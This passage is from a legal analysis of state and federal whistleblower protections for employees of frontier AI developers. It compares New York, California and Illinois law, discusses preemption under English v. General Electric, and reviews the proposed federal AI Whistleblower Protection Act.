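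An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act protected whistleblowers (Whistleblower Network News, *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). Its replacement has no whistleblower section (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), so workers must rely on Section 740 of the state's labor law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). Section 740 covers former employees and independent contractors, and any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety," however few people are at risk.

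Section 740 usually requires a worker to make a good faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before going to a public body. This is a drawback for someone who distrusts the employer. The worker can skip notifying the company if the danger is imminent and serious, or if a supervisor would probably conceal the evidence. A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue, and can win reinstatement, lost pay and, for willful violations, punitive damages.

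The table combines the frontier acts with each state's general whistleblower law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger | Covered employees | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | All employees |
| How serious the danger must be | Specific and substantial, from a catastrophic risk | Substantial and specific | Substantial and specific |
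| Who may report a violation of law | All employees | Same people as for dangers | All employees |
| Must the worker tell the employer first? | No | Usually, before going to a public body | No |
| Anonymous internal channel | Large developers | Not required | Large developers |

New York protects reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking, and so does Illinois under its general whistleblower act. Sayidali and colleagues treat only New York as an exception among states that mostly protect just reports of lawbreaking. California has the most detailed rules for AI workers but protects the fewest people who warn of a danger that breaks no law.

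### Why these rules burden commerce so little

States have long regulated employment under their police power. In *DeCanas v. Bica* (1976), the Supreme Court let California penalize employers who knowingly hired immigrants without lawful status, even though immigration is a federal subject. The Court called the states' authority over the employment relationship broad, citing child labor laws, minimum wages and workers' compensation as examples.

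A ban on retaliation also has little effect on trade between states. It applies equally to local and out-of-state employers and does not affect what a developer sells in other states. A challenger could therefore show almost no burden on interstate commerce under Pike balancing.

The First Amendment objection is weak too. The developer must tell employees about their rights, but that notice is factual, like the minimum wage posters employers already display. The reports are the employees' speech, and the law bars the developer from punishing employees for making them.

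### The nuclear worker's case

The best precedent for the states is the U.S. Supreme Court's *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990). Vera English was a laboratory technician at a General Electric (GE) nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina. In February 1984, she complained to GE and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that coworkers were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When GE did not act, she left a contaminated table uncleaned and marked the spots with red tape. Days later, she showed her supervisor that the contamination was still there.

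GE accused English of knowingly failing to clean up contamination, moved her to other work and ended her employment that July. Federal law forbade nuclear employers to retaliate against whistleblowers, and an administrative judge found that GE had done so. But English had missed the 30-day deadline for complaining to the Labor Department, so the Secretary of Labor dismissed her case.

She then sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She alleged that GE had removed her from the laboratory under guard "as if she were a criminal," kept her under constant surveillance, mocked her as paranoid and isolated her from coworkers even at lunch. The lower courts held that federal law preempted her claim, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

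GE argued that Congress had occupied the field of nuclear safety, including remedies for whistleblowers. Justice Harry Blackmun answered that Congress had meant the federal whistleblower law mainly to protect employees, and had put the Labor Department, not the nuclear regulator, in charge of it. Under GE's theory, he wrote, a state could not even prosecute an employer who hired thugs to beat up a whistleblower at work.

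English argued that a state law falls outside the federal field whenever it has a purpose other than safety. Blackmun also rejected that argument, because a law with another purpose still enters the field if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiation safety. English's claim might have some effect, since a company that finds retaliation expensive may fix the hazard instead, but he considered that effect too indirect. In *Silkwood*, the plutonium case, the Court had allowed punitive damages for radiation injuries themselves, which put much more pressure on safety decisions.

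The Court then rejected three arguments that her claim conflicted with particular parts of the federal whistleblower law:

- **The federal law denied protection to employees who deliberately caused a safety violation.** That limit applied only to the federal remedy. Even if Congress had wanted to deny such employees every remedy, state law would have to give way only for them, and the administrative judge had found that English was not one of them.
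- **It did not generally allow punitive damages.** A state may impose more liability than federal law does unless Congress indicates otherwise.
- **It set short deadlines.** GE said that workers with a state remedy would skip the federal one, leaving regulators unaware of hazards. Blackmun saw some force in this but thought it too speculative. Many whistleblowers suffer retaliation precisely because they have already told the regulators.

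The federal government had supported English. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief For The United States As Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* argued that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar her suit.

### Is the AI case easier?

Under current law, state whistleblower protections for frontier AI workers are much easier to defend against preemption than the state claim in *English v. General Electric*. The Supreme Court held that federal law did not preempt English's claim, even though Congress had taken over nuclear safety and created a federal remedy for the same retaliation. Congress has done neither for frontier AI.

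English v. General Electric would help states less if Congress later took over AI safety completely. The North Carolina law in that case protected anyone from outrageous treatment, and the Court stressed that the law was not motivated by safety concerns. California wrote its whistleblower chapter specifically to address "Catastrophic Risks in AI Foundation Models," in the words of its heading. A developer could argue that this safety motive puts the chapter in the area Congress had taken over. California would reply that its rules, like the federal nuclear provision, protect employees and leave safety decisions to others. New York's Section 740 would be less exposed to this argument because it covers every industry.

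A narrower federal law could still weaken the protections indirectly. If H.R. 9925, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, displaced California's duties to publish and report, employees would have fewer state violations to disclose, though they could still report catastrophic dangers.

Airline cases show how much depends on the wording of an express preemption clause. In 2002, the Eighth Circuit held that the clause in the Airline Deregulation Act preempted a flight attendant's claim under Minnesota's whistleblower law. The full court overruled that decision in *Watson v. Air Methods* (2017) and let a flight paramedic who had reported safety violations sue under Missouri law. If Congress barred states from regulating AI development in general terms, developers and employees could spend years disputing whether the ban covered whistleblower claims.

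### Employees in other states

SB 53's whistleblower chapter has no territorial limit, but California's courts have dealt with such labor laws before. *Sullivan v. Oracle* concerned three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona and sometimes worked in California. The California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law covered their full days and weeks of work there. When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court rejected Oracle's dormant commerce clause defense because California treated visitors the same as its own residents.

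In *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), pilots and flight attendants who worked mostly outside California sought the detailed pay statements that California law requires. The California Supreme Court held that the requirement covers people who do most of their work in California, as well as interstate transportation workers who are based there and do not work mainly in any one state. Coverage does not depend on where the employee lives or where the company has its headquarters. The court warned that other labor laws might apply more broadly or more narrowly.

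A safety researcher who lives in Nevada but works in a San Francisco office would therefore almost certainly have SB 53's protection, while one who works full time in a Seattle office probably would not. The Seattle case is harder if executives in San Francisco decide to fire the researcher. Retaliation, unlike a pay statement, is a wrongful decision, so the researcher could rely on the fact that it was made in California, but after *Ward* a court might well look to the place of work. SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees who work remotely, but it does not specify whether "remotely" includes working from other states.

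A developer might try to avoid California law by specifying in its employment contracts that another state's law applies. California's Labor Code largely prevents this for employees who primarily live and work in California. They can cancel a term imposed as a condition of employment if it would take away California's protection in a dispute that arises in the state. The main exception is for employees whose own lawyers negotiated the term.

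Arbitration is harder for states to control. The Federal Arbitration Act generally makes agreements to arbitrate enforceable, and in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023) the Ninth Circuit held that the Act preempted a California law that barred employers from requiring workers to sign them. A developer may therefore be able to move a retaliation claim from a public court to a private arbitrator. The employee could still pursue the claim, but would lose much of the publicity that helped Kokotajlo.

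### Secrets and group complaints

The federal ban on showing classified test results to an auditor without clearance also bars an employee from showing them to a state official without clearance. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with the federal government. These limits would remove only part of the protection, and *English* supports treating preemption that narrowly. An employee could still take the results to a federal official with the right clearance. For export-controlled data, the employee could describe the danger without giving technical details, or make sure no foreign citizen receives them.

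Trade secrets are less of a problem. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official, including a state official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover a report of a danger that breaks no law, but the frontier acts narrow that gap. For example, an employee who reports that a developer skipped a test promised in its framework is reporting a suspected violation of SB 53.

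The National Labor Relations Act raises a more complicated preemption question. It protects employees who act together over their working conditions, and under *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), states generally may not regulate conduct that the act arguably protects or prohibits. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. If a developer punished current employees for signing such a letter, it could argue that their claims belonged before the National Labor Relations Board. In *English*, the Court distinguished the act from federal nuclear law because the act regulates labor relations so comprehensively.

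The preemption argument would fail against most SB 53 claims. A lone tester who privately reports a bioweapons risk is not acting with coworkers over working conditions, and the National Labor Relations Board does not decide whether a model is dangerous. *Garmon* also has an exception for matters of deep local concern, which could cover retaliation for warnings about mass deaths.

### The federal bill

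The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. As of early December 2026, neither version is known to have become law.

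The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would protect more people than SB 53. Employees, former employees and independent contractors could report violations of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger." They could tell regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or their own managers. A worker would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would also prevent employers from forcing these claims into arbitration, which Congress has the power to do and California does not.

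State protections would still be useful if the bill passed. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 that neither violated federal law nor posed a substantial danger would need California's remedy, because the bill would not cover the report. The bill neither preempts state remedies nor expressly preserves them. They should remain in force under *English*, because a federal remedy does not by itself displace a state one. Congress could remove any doubt by adding one sentence, as it did in 1992 when it amended the statute at issue in *English* to preserve nuclear workers' rights under state law.
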